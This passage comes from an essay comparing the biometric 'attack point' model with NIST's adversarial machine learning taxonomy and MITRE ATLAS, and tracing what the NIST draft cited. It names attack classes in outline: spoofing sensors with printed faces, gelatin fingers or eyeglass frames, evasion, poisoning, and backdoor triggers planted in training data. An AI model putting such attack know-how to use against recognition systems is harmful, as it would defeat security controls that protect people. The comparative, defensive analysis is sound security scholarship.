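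ATLAS covers the sensor somewhat more fully. MITRE defines AI Model Access as ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to "access to the physical environment where data is collected", and names "a sensor platform" as a possible target of Initial Access. In the copy of the catalogue kept by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, one technique covers physical countermeasures, including patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers or light bulbs that disrupt the sensor. A fake beard and a blinded camera therefore fall under the same entry, whereas a biometric tester would want to know whether the beard gets past the matcher and what the system does when the camera fails.

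ATLAS has recently grown in other areas. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They highlight its work on large language models and on AI agents, which take actions with little human oversight.

Decision logic, which includes the threshold, the fusion rule, the limit on attempts and the operator's power to overrule, gets the least attention. NIST's categories end at the model's output, whether that is a label or a confidence value. NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries and calls this relatively small, but 1,000 is far more than a door that locks after five failures would allow.

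Biometric systems that combine several traits loosely resemble the models NIST discusses that process several kinds of data at once, such as pictures and text. Some studies found that such models resist attacks better, and others found them vulnerable when the attacker manipulates every kind of data together. In biometrics, the outcome depended on the fusion rule, which NIST's taxonomy does not include.

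### A map and a timetable

Many of these gaps arise because the biometric model is a data-flow diagram of a running system, while a lifecycle taxonomy describes a sequence of periods. In the biometric model, an arrow from the feature extractor to the matcher means that features travel along that route each time somebody uses the system, and the whole process takes about a second. The step from training to deployment in a lifecycle taxonomy is a move from one period to the next, and the two may be years apart and involve different companies.

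Most of the eleven points therefore fall within one NIST stage, deployment. The attack-point model reduces the whole training stage, which NIST covers in detail, to the box marked "feature extractor".

The attack-point diagram and the lifecycle taxonomy also suit different readers. The storeroom's owner can encrypt a channel, move the database or post a guard at the sensor, and the diagram shows where these defences apply. The owner cannot inspect the images used to train a vendor's network, so a warning about the training stage is mainly useful to the vendor, or to a buyer who wants to know what to ask before signing a contract.

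A security analyst needs both the attack point and the lifecycle stage to identify an attack. A printed face held up to the camera is always an attack at point 1, but it may be evasion or, if the system learns from it, poisoning. At enrolment, it creates a template for a false identity. If the picture contains a pattern planted in the training data, presenting it is the last step of a backdoor attack.

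Biometric researchers began adding time to their diagram long before NIST's draft. The IBM group added enrolment in 2002, which is in effect the same data flow run at an earlier date. The Cagliari group's update threshold and update policy extend this to a system that keeps enrolling. Neither group included the earlier stage of training the extractor.

### Citations, examples and people

The draft by Tabassi and colleagues has 30 references, none by Ratha, Jain or Matsumoto, so it doesn't cite the sources for the IBM attack points, Jain's classification by cause or the gelatin fingers. Its only biometric example is in one of the 104 glossary entries, which describes an attack that fools face recognition by imperceptibly changing a single attribute of a face.

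The absence is less surprising because they found their surveys through keyword searches of the literature on adversarial machine learning, which were unlikely to turn up an article about fingerprint readers in a 2001 systems journal. It is therefore good evidence that the biometric list was not a source for the draft, but it tells us little about what they had read over their careers.

The resemblance between the Targets axis and the biometric diagram is more directly explained by the survey by Papernot and colleagues, which traces the same path and is one of the draft's five primary sources. The draft's synonyms for attacks in its two phases, "causative" and "exploratory", go back to Barreno's group.

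The draft cites the Cagliari researchers, but for their work on machine learning in general. *Wild Patterns* is another primary source, and 27 glossary entries cite it, including the one for "evasion attack". The draft also cites a paper on linear classifiers co-written by Russu, whose thesis sets out the eleven biometric points, and one by Biggio, Fumera and Roli on combinations of classifiers. It adopts definitions from *Wild Patterns* but leaves out that paper's reference to Matsumoto's artificial fingers.

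Vassilev and colleagues use more biometric material, but only as illustration. Besides citing the ID.me cases and the sunglasses, they call the printed eyeglass frames one of the first attacks that worked in the physical world. They claim in their introduction that adversarial changes have caused people wearing glasses "to be misidentified in high-security settings". If this refers to the printed frames, it goes well beyond what that small indoor test showed. For the first evasion attacks, they cite theoretical work by Kearns and Li from 1988 and the attacks on spam filters from 2004, but not the gelatin fingers of 2002. They say a framework by Cinà and colleagues inspired their classification of poisoning.

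MITRE (2021) stated in its release notes that it had imported fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics from ATT&CK. The other two in the current catalogue, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to machine learning. Biometrics appears in ATLAS through cases such as the camera hijack in Shanghai, which illustrate techniques but were not the source of the tactics.

The 2019 draft is also linked to biometrics through its first author, Elham Tabassi, who had worked at NIST on measuring the quality of fingerprint images. She would have had ample opportunity to come across the numbered attack points, but that does not prove the draft borrowed from them. Her four co-authors worked for MITRE. The acknowledgments list a NIST colleague, ten reviewers from MITRE and three from universities, and do not mention biometric research.
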